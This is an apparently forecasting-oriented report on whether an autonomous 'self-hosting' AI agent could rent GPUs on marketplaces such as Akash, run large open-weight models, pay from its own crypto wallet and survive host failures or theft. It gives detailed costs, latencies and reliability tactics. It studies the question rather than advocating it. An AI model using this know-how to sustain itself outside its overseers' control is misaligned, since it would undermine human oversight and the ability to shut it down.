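Consumer cards are the cheapest to rent. On 25 November 2026, an RTX 4090 cost an average of $0.36 an hour on Akash and an RTX 5090 $0.58. The price of data-centre cards depends heavily on the kind of seller. The H100 prices below are mainly from *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), and the H200 prices from a similar comparison by Akash Network.

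| Seller | Kind of seller | H100, per hour | H200, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai | Company-run marketplace | from about $1.73, interruptible | — |
| RunPod | Marketplace and specialized cloud | $1.99–2.89 | $4.59 |
| Akash | Token network | $2.73 | $3.85 |
| Lambda | Specialized AI cloud | $3.29–3.99 | — |
| Nebius | Specialized AI cloud | — | $4.50 |
| CoreWeave | Specialized AI cloud, in groups of eight | $6.16 | $6.31 |
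| Amazon Web Services | Mainstream cloud | $6.88 | — |
| Microsoft Azure | Mainstream cloud | $6.98–12.29 | — |
| Google Cloud | Mainstream cloud, in groups of eight | $11.06 | — |

Narahari checked most of the H100 prices on 12 September and Akash's on 3 November. Akash's H100 price was the same on 25 November. The H200 prices date from 20 August, except Akash's, which is from 22 October. Both comparisons appear on Akash's website, so Akash has an interest in the result, but Narahari checked the figures against a separate price index and the competitors' own pages. Akash's H200 comparison lists prices from $3.85 to $10.60 across all the sellers it covers.

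The prices are for somewhat different products. Vast.ai's lowest price is for a machine that another renter can take over by bidding more. The cheaper RunPod and Lambda H100s fit ordinary expansion slots and have slower memory than the version Akash sells. Akash's price is an average weighted by how many GPUs each provider offers, and individual bids ranged from $2.04 to $3.16 on 3 November.

On November 25th, Akash's price table had no entry for the H200, although the same page still recommended the card for some jobs. Akash calculates the table's average prices from recent bids, so perhaps nobody had offered an H200 for rent lately.

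A self-hosting agent needs memory above all, so price per gigabyte is a useful way to compare GPUs. An RTX 3090 on Akash cost $0.16 an hour for 24 GB, or about 0.7 cents per gigabyte. An RTX 4090 cost 1.5 cents per gigabyte, an H200 2.7 cents and an H100 3.4 cents. Old gaming cards are therefore the cheapest source of memory, but a large model would have to be split among many of them, and the time they spent exchanging data could cancel the saving.

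### Rents rose in 2026

GPUs normally become cheaper to rent as they age, and the H100 did so until late 2025. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an index that combines prices from large clouds, smaller clouds and marketplaces. The index fell from $5.78 an hour in the first quarter of 2024 to $2.84 in October 2025, then barely changed, reaching $2.80 in March 2026.

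H100s became scarce even though the index stayed stable. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.45–1.95 an hour in October 2025 to $2.10–2.70 in April 2026, and SemiAnalysis marked H100s without a contract as sold out from February onwards. The index may have missed this because it gives extra weight to large clouds, whose posted prices may not have changed even when all their machines were rented.

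SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the shortage to a surge in demand from AI companies and from users of open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi. Narahari says delays to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips probably kept customers on older ones. Mining of a cryptocurrency called Pearl has also pushed up rents for budget GPUs.

Prices were still rising in the autumn. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, using figures from Ornn Data, found that rents since January had risen by 35% for the H100, about 65% for the RTX PRO 6000 workstation card, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year. Its average price on Akash rose 12%, from $1.49 on 3 November to $1.67 on 25 November, though a few bids could account for that in such a small market.

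Because of these increases, a self-hosting agent that broke even in January while spending $100 a day on H200s would have needed another $160 a day by autumn to keep the same machines. Akash's fixed prices protect a renter only during the lease, and a provider that can charge someone else more has good reason to end it. The agent's income might also have risen if competing model services raised their prices, but it would not necessarily have kept up with the cost of GPUs.

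Li and colleagues report that in May 2026 the exchange operator CME Group and the data firm Silicon Data announced futures contracts based on rental prices for the H100 and B200. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, about a month of one GPU. It pays out in cash, so it could compensate renters for a rise in prices but would not secure them a GPU.

### Why the marketplace is cheaper

The simplest reason for the low prices is that many owners already bought their hardware for something else. An RTX 4090 draws at most about 450 watts, so its electricity costs less than 7 cents an hour at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the card would otherwise sit idle, its owner makes money renting it out at $0.36 an hour, even if that rate would never justify buying one. A company that builds a data centre to rent out GPUs also has to recover the cost of the chips, the building and the staff. Open bidding then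 pushes prices towards the lowest that any capable owner will accept.

This explanation works best for gaming cards, because few people have a spare H100, and even the cheaper version costs about $31,000. Akash's low H100 price may partly reflect the incentive programmes, in which case it may not last if the community fund stops paying.

Large clouds charge more partly because they include more. Narahari lists compliance certifications, data centres in many regions, managed services and guarantees about where data is stored. A bank may need all of these, but an agent that serves an open-weight model to anonymous customers may need none of them and could save a significant amount by going without. Akash also doesn't charge for moving data out, as mainstream clouds commonly do.

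Other omissions would matter more to an agent. Akash publishes uptime statistics for each provider of its ordinary rentals, but it guarantees uptime by contract only for reserved clusters. Customers have to request a quote for those clusters. The GPU price also excludes processor time, ordinary memory and storage, which Akash estimates in a separate calculator.

The discount depends on the provider and GPU being compared. Akash's H100 costs 60% less than Amazon's but only 32% less than Lambda's equivalent, and its H200 costs 14% less than Nebius's. Customers who commit to a year can get similar or lower prices elsewhere. Akash's average price in November was $2.73 an hour, slightly above the $2.10–2.70 range that SemiAnalysis recorded for one-year contracts in April, though contract prices may have risen since.

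Most agents could not use those contracts. SemiAnalysis notes that they typically require a quarter of the price in advance, which comes to about $5,300 per GPU at $2.40 an hour. The seller would also want to be able to enforce the remaining payments. Overclock Labs' *Akash Unveils Akash Forwards, Bringing Commodity-Style Forward Trading to AI Compute* (2026), published on 17 November, announces contracts for GPU time delivered at a later date. Akash still listed the product as "coming soon" at the end of November. If such contracts become available to anyone with a wallet, an agent with savings could fix its rent in advance.

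## Whether the rented machines can run a large model

A fixed rent is useful to a self-hosting agent only if the rented machine can hold the agent's model. Most kinds of GPU on Akash have too little memory for a large model, so the agent may have to split the model across several GPUs.

### How much memory a model needs

The basic rule is

$$\text{GPU memory} \approx \text{parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter} + \text{cache}$$

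A model's weights are numbers called parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, a billion parameters take 2 GB. Quantization, which rounds the numbers to fewer bits, reduces this to 1 GB at 8 bits or 0.5 GB at 4 bits, usually with some loss of accuracy. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) describes the loss at 8 bits as negligible.

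The cache holds intermediate results for the text the model is working on. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and write one token at a time. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so the GPU stores the results for those tokens instead of computing them again. Borzunov and colleagues calculate that a model the size of GPT-3, with 96 layers each 12,288 numbers wide, needs a 9.6 GB cache for 2,048 tokens, or about 4.7 MB per token. An agent that kept a 100,000-token record of its work in such a model would need about 470 GB for the cache alone. Newer models compress the cache, often by a large factor, but each simultaneous request still needs its own cache.

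Many recent large models are "mixtures of experts". Their layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Mistral Large 4, from the French developer Mistral, for example, has 1.05 trillion parameters but uses only 52 billion for any one token, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). Mistral published the weights on 29 October 2026, and news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that each step uses four of 128 experts plus one that is always active.

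Using only 5% of the parameters per token greatly reduces computation but not the memory needed, because the next token may need different experts. This is a disadvantage for renters of small cards, who can usually find enough arithmetic speed but not enough memory.

### A trillion parameters on rented cards

At 4 bits, the weights of Mistral Large 4 take about 525 GB. The table compares four sets of GPUs that could hold them, using Akash's autumn prices for the GPUs alone.

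| GPUs | Total memory | Left for cache | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H200s in one server | 1,128 GB | 603 GB | $30.80 |
| Eight H100s in one server | 640 GB | 115 GB | $21.84 |
| Seventeen RTX 5090s | 544 GB | 19 GB | $9.86 |
| Twenty-two RTX 4090s | 528 GB | 3 GB | $7.92 |

The last two rows make the consumer cards look like a better bargain than they are. Model files at 4 bits are somewhat larger than the rule suggests because they also store scaling factors and often keep some layers at higher precision. Splitting a model by whole layers also wastes some memory on each card. An agent would probably need 20 or more RTX 5090s to have room for a useful amount of cache.

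At 8 bits the weights take 1,050 GB, which is too much for the eight H100s and leaves only 78 GB free on the H200s. Every example in Mistral's instructions for running the model uses eight GPUs, according to news.at.

Its predecessor, which has 675 billion parameters, gives an idea of what such models need. *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a guide from the project behind vLLM, a widely used program for running models, recommends eight H200s at 8 bits or four of Nvidia's newer B200s at 4 bits. The 4-bit version works best with less than about 64,000 tokens of context. On older chips such as the H100, it runs no faster than the 8-bit version, but it still uses less memory.

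A single server with eight H100s could run a trillion-parameter model for one or more customers, and would cost about $524 a day to rent on Akash. Probably few Akash providers have such a server, since they averaged four GPUs each in June.

### Splitting the model

There are two main ways to divide a model among GPUs. Tensor parallelism gives every GPU a slice of every layer. The GPUs work on the same layer at the same time, then exchange partial results before starting the next. This makes good use of all the chips, but it requires at least one exchange per layer for every token. In a model with 96 layers, one exchange of 40 milliseconds (ms) per layer would add nearly four seconds to each token.

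Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a block of consecutive layers. Each GPU runs its block and sends the result to the next GPU, so communication happens only between blocks. For a single token in a model the width of GPT-3, each message is about 24 KB, which a 100 Mbit/s connection can carry in 2 ms.

Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* that tensor parallelism is unsuitable for the internet and should stay within a server or a similarly close group of machines. Their system, BloomBee, uses pipelines between sites and can use tensor parallelism within each site.

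Messages get larger when a model reads a long prompt or serves many requests together. At GPT-3's width, 200 tokens produce roughly five megabytes of data. The home speeds below cover the range that Chen and colleagues cite and the typical upload speed of 60 Mbit/s given in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

| Link | Speed | Time to send 5 MB |
|---|---|---|
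| Direct links between H100s in a server | 900 GB/s | 0.006 ms |
| Expansion slot (PCIe 4.0, 16 lanes) | 31.5 GB/s | 0.16 ms |
| Data-centre Ethernet in BloomBee's tests | 45 Gbit/s | 0.9 ms |
| Fast home connection | 500 Mbit/s | 80 ms |
| Typical home upload | 60 Mbit/s | 670 ms |
| Slow home connection | 20 Mbit/s | 2,000 ms |

A desktop GPU needs only 1–3 ms to compute one layer, so it would spend most of its time waiting for a home connection. Chen and colleagues say that sending 5 MB from a typical home takes 25–200 ms, but it would take longer at the connection speeds they cite.

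### The delay for a single stream

In a pipeline, one token has to pass through every GPU before the model can start on the next. The speed for a single stream of text is therefore

$$\text{tokens per second} = \frac{1}{\sum_i \left(t_{\text{compute},i} + t_{\text{network},i}\right)}$$

where the sum runs over all the stages. Suppose that 17 consumer cards are in different places, and that each message takes 40 ms to arrive. There are 16 hops between cards and one back to the start, so each token spends 0.68 seconds on the network. Even with infinitely fast GPUs, the model would write only about 1.5 tokens a second. If the machines were closer together and each hop took 10 ms, the limit would be about 5.9.

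At 1.5 tokens a second, a 1,000-token answer takes more than 11 minutes. Agents work in long chains of steps, each based on the last, so a task with a hundred such answers would take about 19 hours.

Buying more bandwidth would barely help, because most of the 40 ms is the time a signal takes to cross the distance and pass through network equipment. Borzunov and colleagues tested this with BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, on ten RTX 3090s serving ten users at once. Cutting the bandwidth from 1 Gbit/s to 100 Mbit/s lowered each user's speed from 1.17 to 1.05 tokens a second. Then raising the round-trip delay from under 5 ms to 100 ms lowered it to 0.34.

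Bandwidth matters more when the agent reads. If it feeds a 10,000-token web page into a model of GPT-3's width, each link has to carry about 246 MB, which takes 33 seconds at 60 Mbit/s. The software can divide the page into chunks so that several links are busy at once, but the slowest link still limits how fast the whole page gets through.

The number of stages is the easiest part of the delay to reduce. Borzunov and colleagues calculate that BLOOM would naively need 44 RTX 3070s, with 44 rounds of communication for every token. Quantization shortens the pipeline by fitting more layers on each card. Newer systems also aim for fewer stages. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name, from the company Gradient and academic partners, that keeps each copy of the model within one region and uses as few stages as possible. BloomBee moves cache into ordinary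 memory so that it needs fewer GPUs, and leaves out machines whose connections are too slow. Both systems work better the less they rely on a widely scattered network.

### What batching can rescue

In a pipeline with a single stream, 16 of the 17 cards are idle at any moment. Batching puts them to use by running many requests together. A GPU can process one token from each of 32 requests in a single step, so the requests share the network delay. In the example, 32 requests would produce about 47 tokens a second in total, but each request would still get only 1.5 tokens a second.

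The total is also lower on slow connections, because a batch sends more data. With 32 requests at GPT-3's width, each message grows to 0.79 MB and takes an extra 105 ms at 60 Mbit/s. Each request gets about 0.4 tokens a second, and the batch gets 13 in total. BloomBee recovers part of this loss by compressing the data and splitting the batch into smaller groups, so a GPU can work on one group while another is in transit. In a test at 20 Mbit/s, the two techniques together raised throughput by 76%.

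Every request in the batch needs its own cache, too, and the 17 cards have at most 19 GB left among them.

Batching is therefore most useful for jobs that don't depend on one another and can wait, such as summarizing a large collection of documents overnight. Chen and colleagues aim BloomBee at such work. *TD-Pipe* (2025), which studies pipelines on ordinary hardware without fast direct links, likewise finds them promising for bulk work but a poor first choice when users are waiting. An agent with many small, independent jobs could fill a batch, but batching would not speed up one long task in which every step depends on the previous one.

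Speculative decoding can speed up a single stream. A small model proposes several possible next tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If it accepts three tokens on average, each trip through the pipeline produces three tokens instead of one. The drawback is that the machines have to send data for every candidate. Ignoring computing time, the equations in Chen and colleagues' paper imply that the method helps only when the bandwidth *S* satisfies

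$$S > \frac{B\,(N-a)\,D}{(a-1)\,t}$$

Here *B* is the number of requests in the batch, *N* the number of candidates per request, *a* the average number accepted, *D* the data per token and *t* the delay per hop. With 16 candidates, three accepted, 24 KB per token and 40 ms per hop, a single request needs about 32 Mbit/s and a batch of 32 needs about 1 Gbit/s.

That is consistent with BloomBee's results for batches of 32. Speculative decoding sped the system up by 12.5% on the data-centre network, made almost no difference at 500 Mbit/s and slowed it down at 250 Mbit/s, even after BloomBee discarded the least promising candidates. A lone agent should gain more. Under these assumptions, the 17-card pipeline could go from 1.5 to nearly 4 tokens a second on 500 Mbit/s links, which is still slow for an agent with long tasks.

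### Measured speeds

Most of this research builds on Petals or uses it for comparison. The system, first described in *Petals* (2022), lets volunteers each host part of a large model. A year later, Borzunov and colleagues tested it on 14 servers in homes and university labs across Europe and North America. The servers ran BLOOM at 0.83 tokens a second for one user, compared with 2.46 on three A100s in a single server.

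BloomBee extends Petals. Its most realistic test used an A100 in California and two consumer cards, one in New Jersey and one in Canada, connected by links of 280–643 Mbit/s. The system served a batch of 32 requests using LLaMA-30B, which has about 30 billion parameters. The last column below divides the total by the number of requests.

| System | Model | Machines | Total tokens per second | Per stream |
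|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petals, 2023 | BLOOM, 176B | 14 servers on two continents | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Petals, 2026 test | LLaMA-30B | Three distant GPUs | 89 | 2.8 |
| Helix, 2026 test | LLaMA-30B | Three distant GPUs | 66 | 2.1 |
| BloomBee, 2026 | LLaMA-30B | Three distant GPUs | 108 | 3.4 |

The per-stream speeds in the 2026 tests are higher mainly because the model is smaller and the pipeline is shorter. BloomBee beat Petals by only 21% on the same machines, so three years of better software had not removed the delay. BloomBee's own developers reported this result, and their larger gains came from tests that limited the bandwidth between machines in one data centre.

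To isolate the effect of distance, they also ran LLaMA-30B through Petals on three RTX 5090s, first in one data centre and then in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Network transfers between the machines rose from 18% of the running time to 57%.

Tong and colleagues tested Parallax by running Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on seven consumer cards in separate data centres about 10 ms apart. Parallax made its largest gain over HexGen, an earlier system, at 16 bits, where it completed 0.40 requests a second and HexGen completed 0.11. In one test at 8 bits, the figures were 0.43 and 0.33. They also report average delays of around 40 ms per request, which is too short for a complete answer over such a network. These may be times per token or have the wrong unit, so the throughput figures are safer to use.

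The recent experiments also provide little evidence about models that need to be split across machines. At 4 bits, both LLaMA-30B and Qwen3-32B take about 16 GB and fit on a single RTX 4090, so a renter would have no reason to spread them over several cities. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (August 2026) still cites BLOOM at about one step a second as the Petals result. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025) describes how best to place layers and route requests in such systems as an open problem. A better solution would shorten some pipelines, but it couldn't remove the time data takes to travel between machines.

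A single server can also run a model that is too big for its GPU by keeping the weights in ordinary memory and copying them to the GPU as needed, which researchers call offloading. This was very slow for older models. Borzunov and colleagues calculate that OPT-175B, which uses all its weights for every token, would take 11 seconds per token even with ideal hardware. Petals was at least ten times faster in their tests.

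Mixtures of experts make offloading much more competitive. At 4 bits, Mistral Large 4 uses 26 GB of weights per token, which the expansion slot in that calculation can transfer in 0.83 seconds. One consumer card in a server with about 600 GB of ordinary memory could reach 1.2 tokens a second at best, close to the limit for 17 cards spread across the internet. The offloading software in the 2023 tests achieved only about a quarter of its theoretical speed, but newer software can keep the most frequently used layers on the GPU. The single server would also depend on one owner instead of 17, any of whom could drop out.

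### Models that fit on one card

An agent with one rented GPU avoids these delays altogether, provided it accepts a smaller model. The sizes below cover the weights only.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Smallest practical setup at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 16 GB | One 24 GB card |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 35 GB | One 80 GB card or two 24 GB cards |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 60 GB | One 80 GB card, with limited cache |
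| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 525 GB | Eight 80 GB cards |

Mistral Small 4, released in March 2026, is close to the largest model that one data-centre card can run. It is another mixture-of-experts model and uses only 6 billion parameters per token. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* describes it as suitable for general chat, coding, complex reasoning and agent work.

The instructions in Hugging Face's *mistralai/Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603-NVFP4* use two GPUs for the 4-bit version. They allow up to 262,144 tokens of context and 128 simultaneous requests, and limit the program to 80% of the GPU memory. On one 80 GB card, the 80% limit would leave only about 4 GB for the cache. An agent that ran one task at a time could raise the memory limit and accept a shorter context.

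A single GPU would run the model much faster than a pipeline of machines connected over the internet. The GPU has to read about 3 GB of weights for each token, and an 80 GB A100 can read around 2,000 GB a second, so its theoretical limit is above 600 tokens a second. Actual speeds would be well below that, but they would have to be hundreds of times below the limit to be as slow as the internet pipeline. In November, an A100 cost about $40 a day on Akash, and an RTX 4090, which can run a model like Qwen3-32B, cost about $9 a day.

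It is harder to judge whether such a model is capable enough to earn that rent. Mistral is describing its own product, and a model that handles short coding problems well may still lose track of a task that lasts several hours. Parameter count is also a poor guide, since a well-trained small model can match a much larger one.

Even the strongest open-weight models trail the best closed ones. According to Mistral, Large 4 has the highest score of any Western open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several capability tests, but it trails open models from China. A ranking of open models doesn't measure how much the closed models' lead matters for a particular job, and for simple work it may matter very little.

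Besides the gap between open and closed models, a self-hosting agent on a GPU marketplace typically faces a second gap between the best open-weight models and those it can afford to run. An agent with a single card would compete against API-dependent agents that use the best closed models. Forecasters who track only the first gap will overestimate what a self-hosting agent can do on one or two cheap cards.

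Licences can also restrict the use of the larger models. Anyone offering Mistral Large 4 as a service needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral, according to news.at. Mistral Small 4 has the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

### Training over the internet

Training a new model across scattered machines is a separate problem, which an agent can avoid by downloading existing weights. With the simplest method, training a 671-billion-parameter model over 60 Mbit/s connections would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI. Developers reduce communication by having each site train alone for many steps between exchanges and compress what it sends. As of December 2025, the largest models trained this way had used about 1,000 times less computing power than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The computing power used in these runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with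 fivefold at the frontier, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI thinks that large runs are technically feasible but doubts that these projects can gather enough hardware to catch up this decade. It estimates that INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained over the internet, performs about as well as a conventionally trained 1.5-billion-parameter model with a similar computing budget. Even so, Epoch AI expects such projects to limit what governments can control by regulating large data centres, because smaller models could be trained outside those centres.

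## What happens when a host fails or cheats

A self-hosting agent that has found enough GPU memory for its model still depends on a stranger to keep the machine running. The owner can unplug it, lose its internet connection or read the agent's files. Marketplaces publish little that would help an agent estimate how likely any of this is.

### How often hosts fail

Nobody appears to have published a failure rate for a whole GPU marketplace. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) collects long-term outage records for the Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds, but no similar archive seems to cover Vast.ai, Akash or the token networks.

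Marketplaces score individual hosts. Clore.ai, another GPU marketplace, rates uptime of 99% or more as excellent and under 90% as poor in its *Server Rating System*. The scale doesn't show how many servers fall into each band. Vast.ai's reliability score reflects how often a host is online and how often its rentals end abnormally, according to *Economics & operations*, a set of third-party notes. New listings start with a placeholder score. On Akash, a provider can advertise "uptime-guarantee: 99.9%", but for most providers this is only their own claim.

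Akash Network's proposed rating system would require its better providers to complete 98% of their leases and to be online at least 99% of the time over 90 days, which still allows nearly 22 hours offline. The suggested evidence of uptime is weak because providers would post a fingerprint of their inventory to the blockchain at least once every 24 hours, so one could be offline for most of a day without missing a post.

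Data-centre figures give a rough idea of how often hosts might fail and for how long. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) estimates that a GPU server in a data centre ran an average of 67 hours between failures and took 0.3 hours to recover, which gives 99.5% availability. The estimate is conservative because it assumes that every GPU error interrupts the whole server.

*ReclaimNet* (2026) studied a network of 54 volunteered machines on a university campus, which their owners could take back at any time. Over two months, 42% of departures came without notice, mostly around lunchtime and in the early evening. Marketplace hosts are paid to stay, so they are probably more dependable, but some may be much less dependable than a data centre. *Reka Core, Flash, and Edge* (2024), an AI company's account of training on clusters from several vendors, describes frequent failures and large differences between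 providers.

### Losing a machine, or never getting one

Interruptible rentals are the most obvious risk. If an agent on Vast.ai is outbid for its machine, its files stay on that machine, but it may wait a long time to get the GPU back and pays for storage in the meantime.

Large clouds sell similar "spot" machines and normally give a short warning before taking them back. According to *SkyServe* (2024), the warning is two minutes at Amazon and 30 seconds at Microsoft and Google, and is not guaranteed. Starting a large model elsewhere can take several minutes, so the warning is often too short. By Amazon's figures, the chance of interruption is above 20% for spot machines with GPUs and under 5% for those without.

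Price spikes can also hit several kinds of GPU at once. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) found that prices on Vast.ai rose by 46% for the RTX 3080 and 4080 and by 48% for the RTX 4090 after 15 May 2026, during the Pearl mining boom. An agent that had bid 20% above the going rate could have lost access to all three.

An agent that pays the full price can't be outbid, but its host can still go offline. On Akash, if a machine loses power, its lease may stay open and keep charging, and an agent that runs entirely on that machine can't close the lease or rent a replacement. The agent therefore needs at least a small program running elsewhere to monitor the GPU server and control some of the money.

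Some rentals never start. Nanos and colleagues spent hours waiting for bids on Akash, and the network's totals suggest that many orders never become leases. Javed reports in *2025 Year in Review* that 3,135,110 deployments were created in 2025 but only 126,025 new leases, about one for every 25 deployments, compared with one for every 4.5 in 2024.

Renters may abandon orders for their own reasons, and a spam attack in March 2025 may have inflated the count, so this is not a failure rate. But Javed attributes the growth in deployments to AI agents running many short jobs, which is hard to reconcile with a 2% rise in new leases, because a deployment without a lease hasn't run anything.

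Machines that start quickly can also be unreliable. Nanos, Nishball and Patel had an H100 running in under 25 seconds on Hyperbolic, another marketplace. This was the fastest start in their research, but they then found old software on the machine and called reliability the platform's "most critical failure".

### Slow hardware and slow links

An owner can misreport a GPU, but an accurately listed GPU can also run slower than expected. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) cites measurements from five GPU clusters in which performance varied by 8% on average and by up to 22%, with outliers 1.5 times slower than the median GPU. A renter whose machine runs 10% below expectations therefore has little evidence of fraud. In a pipeline spread over several hosts, one slow GPU limits how many requests the others can handle.

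Hosts' specifications don't reliably show how well their machines work. One user in the fast.ai thread *Vast.ai* reports that they gave up choosing good servers by hand and wrote software to test and rate them. An agent could do the same, though it would pay for some bad machines while learning to avoid them. In a review also titled *Vast.ai*, SemiAnalysis calls reliability and performance on the marketplace "unpredictable", although the first machine it tested worked.

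Network links and disks matter most when an agent moves to another host. A 4-bit copy of Mistral Large 4 has 525 GB of weights, which take 70 minutes to transfer over a 1 Gbit/s link. Even on one campus, ReclaimNet measured an average of 820 Mbit/s within buildings but only 240 Mbit/s between them at peak times. Individual links varied by up to 60% within ten minutes.

| Model at 4 bits | Weights | At 10 Gbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s | At 240 Mbit/s |
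|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16 GB | 13 seconds | 2 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60 GB | 48 seconds | 8 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Mistral Large 4 | 525 GB | 7 minutes | 70 minutes | 4.9 hours |

These times assume the disk can keep up. An old hard disk that reads 150 MB a second would need another 58 minutes to load the largest model into the GPUs.

Akash charges from the start of the lease, so an agent renting eight H100s for $21.84 an hour would pay about $25 during the 70-minute download and $106 during the 4.9-hour one. If the server failed every 67 hours and each replacement took 70 minutes to load, the agent would be available 98.3% of the time. This assumes it found another eight-GPU server immediately, which is doubtful on a market as small as Akash.

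### Seventeen hosts instead of one

When a model needs every one of *n* hosts, and each is available a share *a* of the time, the whole is available

$$A = a^n$$

of the time, assuming that the hosts fail independently. If 17 hosts are each up 99% of the time, the whole is up 0.99<sup>17</sup>, or about 84%. That is nearly four hours of downtime a day. Even 17 servers that each fail once in 67 hours would interrupt the agent about every four hours.

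Renting spare hosts helps a great deal. The table shows the share of time that at least 17 hosts are up if the agent rents 17, 18 or 19.

| Each host is up | 17 rented | 18 rented | 19 rented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 91.8% | 99.6% | 99.99% |
| 99% | 84.3% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| 95% | 41.8% | 77.4% | 93.3% |
| 90% | 16.7% | 45.0% | 70.5% |

Two extra RTX 5090s would add $1.16 an hour to a bill of $9.86, or about 12%. In practice the agent would do somewhat worse than the table suggests, because a spare card has room for only one host's share of the model and the agent can't know in advance which host will fail. Once a host fails, loading its share onto the spare, about 31 GB, takes four minutes at 1 Gbit/s.

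The assumption that hosts fail independently matters more. If all 17 hosts shared a power supply that failed 1% of the time, and nothing else failed, they would all be up at the same time 99% of the time instead of 84%, but spares in the same building wouldn't help. Real failures are probably somewhere between these two extremes. ReclaimNet's departures were up to six times as frequent at busy hours as at quiet ones, so a spare was most likely to leave when the agent needed it. Vast.ai identifies data centres by number and country but not by the company that runs them, which makes it hard for renters to spread the risk across companies.

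### Punishing everyone involved

When a job involving several suppliers fails, the renter may not know whom to blame. *Reliability is Blind* (Mont, Bettinger and colleagues, 2025) proposes punishing every supplier involved. The paper comes from researchers in Lyon and at iExec, which runs a decentralized computing marketplace.

Their model treats everything that goes into a task as an "asset", such as a server, a dataset or an application. Each asset has its own chance of causing a failure, *F<sub>a</sub>*. Most assets are reliable and a few are very unreliable. Ignoring failures that arise only from a bad combination of assets, a task fails with probability

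$$F_t = 1 - \prod_a (1 - F_a)$$

The market knows which assets took part and whether the task succeeded, but nothing about who was at fault. Each asset's owner puts up a stake. If the task fails, every asset loses a penalty *P*, and if it succeeds, every asset earns back a smaller reward *R*. An asset breaks even when

$$F_t = \frac{R}{P+R}$$

The market targets a 1% failure rate by setting the reward for each success at 1/99 of the penalty for a failure, so an asset needs 99 successes to recover from one failure. Assets whose tasks fail more than 1% of the time gradually lose their stakes, and the market removes them.

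A reliable asset can still lose its whole stake through bad luck. Insurers use ruin theory to calculate the chance that a run of claims will exhaust their capital before premiums can rebuild it. Here the stake is the capital, the rewards are the premiums and the penalties are the claims. If an asset's failure rate is below the target, its chance of ruin falls exponentially as the stake grows, but if the rate is well above the target, ruin is almost certain whatever the stake.

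Mont and colleagues tested the idea by simulating 10,000 tasks, each using four assets from a pool of 100. The assets failed 4.8% of the time on average, and the target failure rate for tasks was 1%. Between about 10% and 30% of tasks failed without incentives. With incentives, the failure rate fell below 2% after about 4,000 tasks in about 95% of the 100 runs.

The size of the stake involved a trade-off. In the version that also favoured assets with large remaining stakes, 98.6% of the removed assets were unreliable when the stake was worth ten penalties, but only 31% were when it was worth two. The larger market, with 1,000 assets, was slow to improve. Its average failure rate was still 9.5% after 10,000 tasks and 4.6% after 30,000.

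The paper did not test a live market. Its simulations left out failures caused by combinations of assets, such as a dataset too large for a server, and it leaves deliberate attacks to future work. For example, someone who loses a stake might return under a new name. The printed formula for the highest acceptable failure rate of a single asset seems to lack a "1 −". It gives 99.75% for four assets and a 1% target, when the limit should be 0.25%.

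If a model were split across 17 hosts, the same target would allow each host a failure rate of only 0.06%. Hosts that were up 99% of the time would lose their stakes, mostly because of other hosts' failures. The scheme therefore suits short tasks with few suppliers better than an agent's long-running pipeline.

### What a host can see and steal

A host can harm an agent without failing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that the host of an ordinary machine can read the model's weights, prompts, answers and cache. The host could also change the agent's instructions so that the agent worked for someone else.

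A host that steals an agent's model weights does little harm if the agent uses a model anyone can download, rather than a version it trained itself. Customers' data and passwords are more valuable. With the keys to the agent's wallet, the host might take all its savings, and nobody can reverse a normal cryptocurrency transfer.

Vast.ai's *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance* argues that hosts have little incentive to look at customers' data, because they would risk a reputation built over time and because finding and exploiting valuable data takes effort. This is reasonable for training images but much less so for a wallet, since its balance is visible on the blockchain. If an agent keeps a month's rent in reserve, its host can make as much by stealing it as from a month of honest hosting.

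An agent can limit the damage by keeping its main wallet on another server and leaving only a small balance on the GPU machine. But whoever runs the other server may be able to read the keys. Splitting control of the wallet among several servers avoids relying on one host, but the agent can't pay when too many of the servers are offline.

Trusted execution environments address the problem more directly, but Nvidia's GPUs have had them only since the H100's generation of data-centre chips. A100s and gaming cards, the cheapest sources of memory, don't have them. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypts data travelling between the CPU and the GPU, but not the GPU's own memory or its direct links to other GPUs. Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-centre chips encrypt both.

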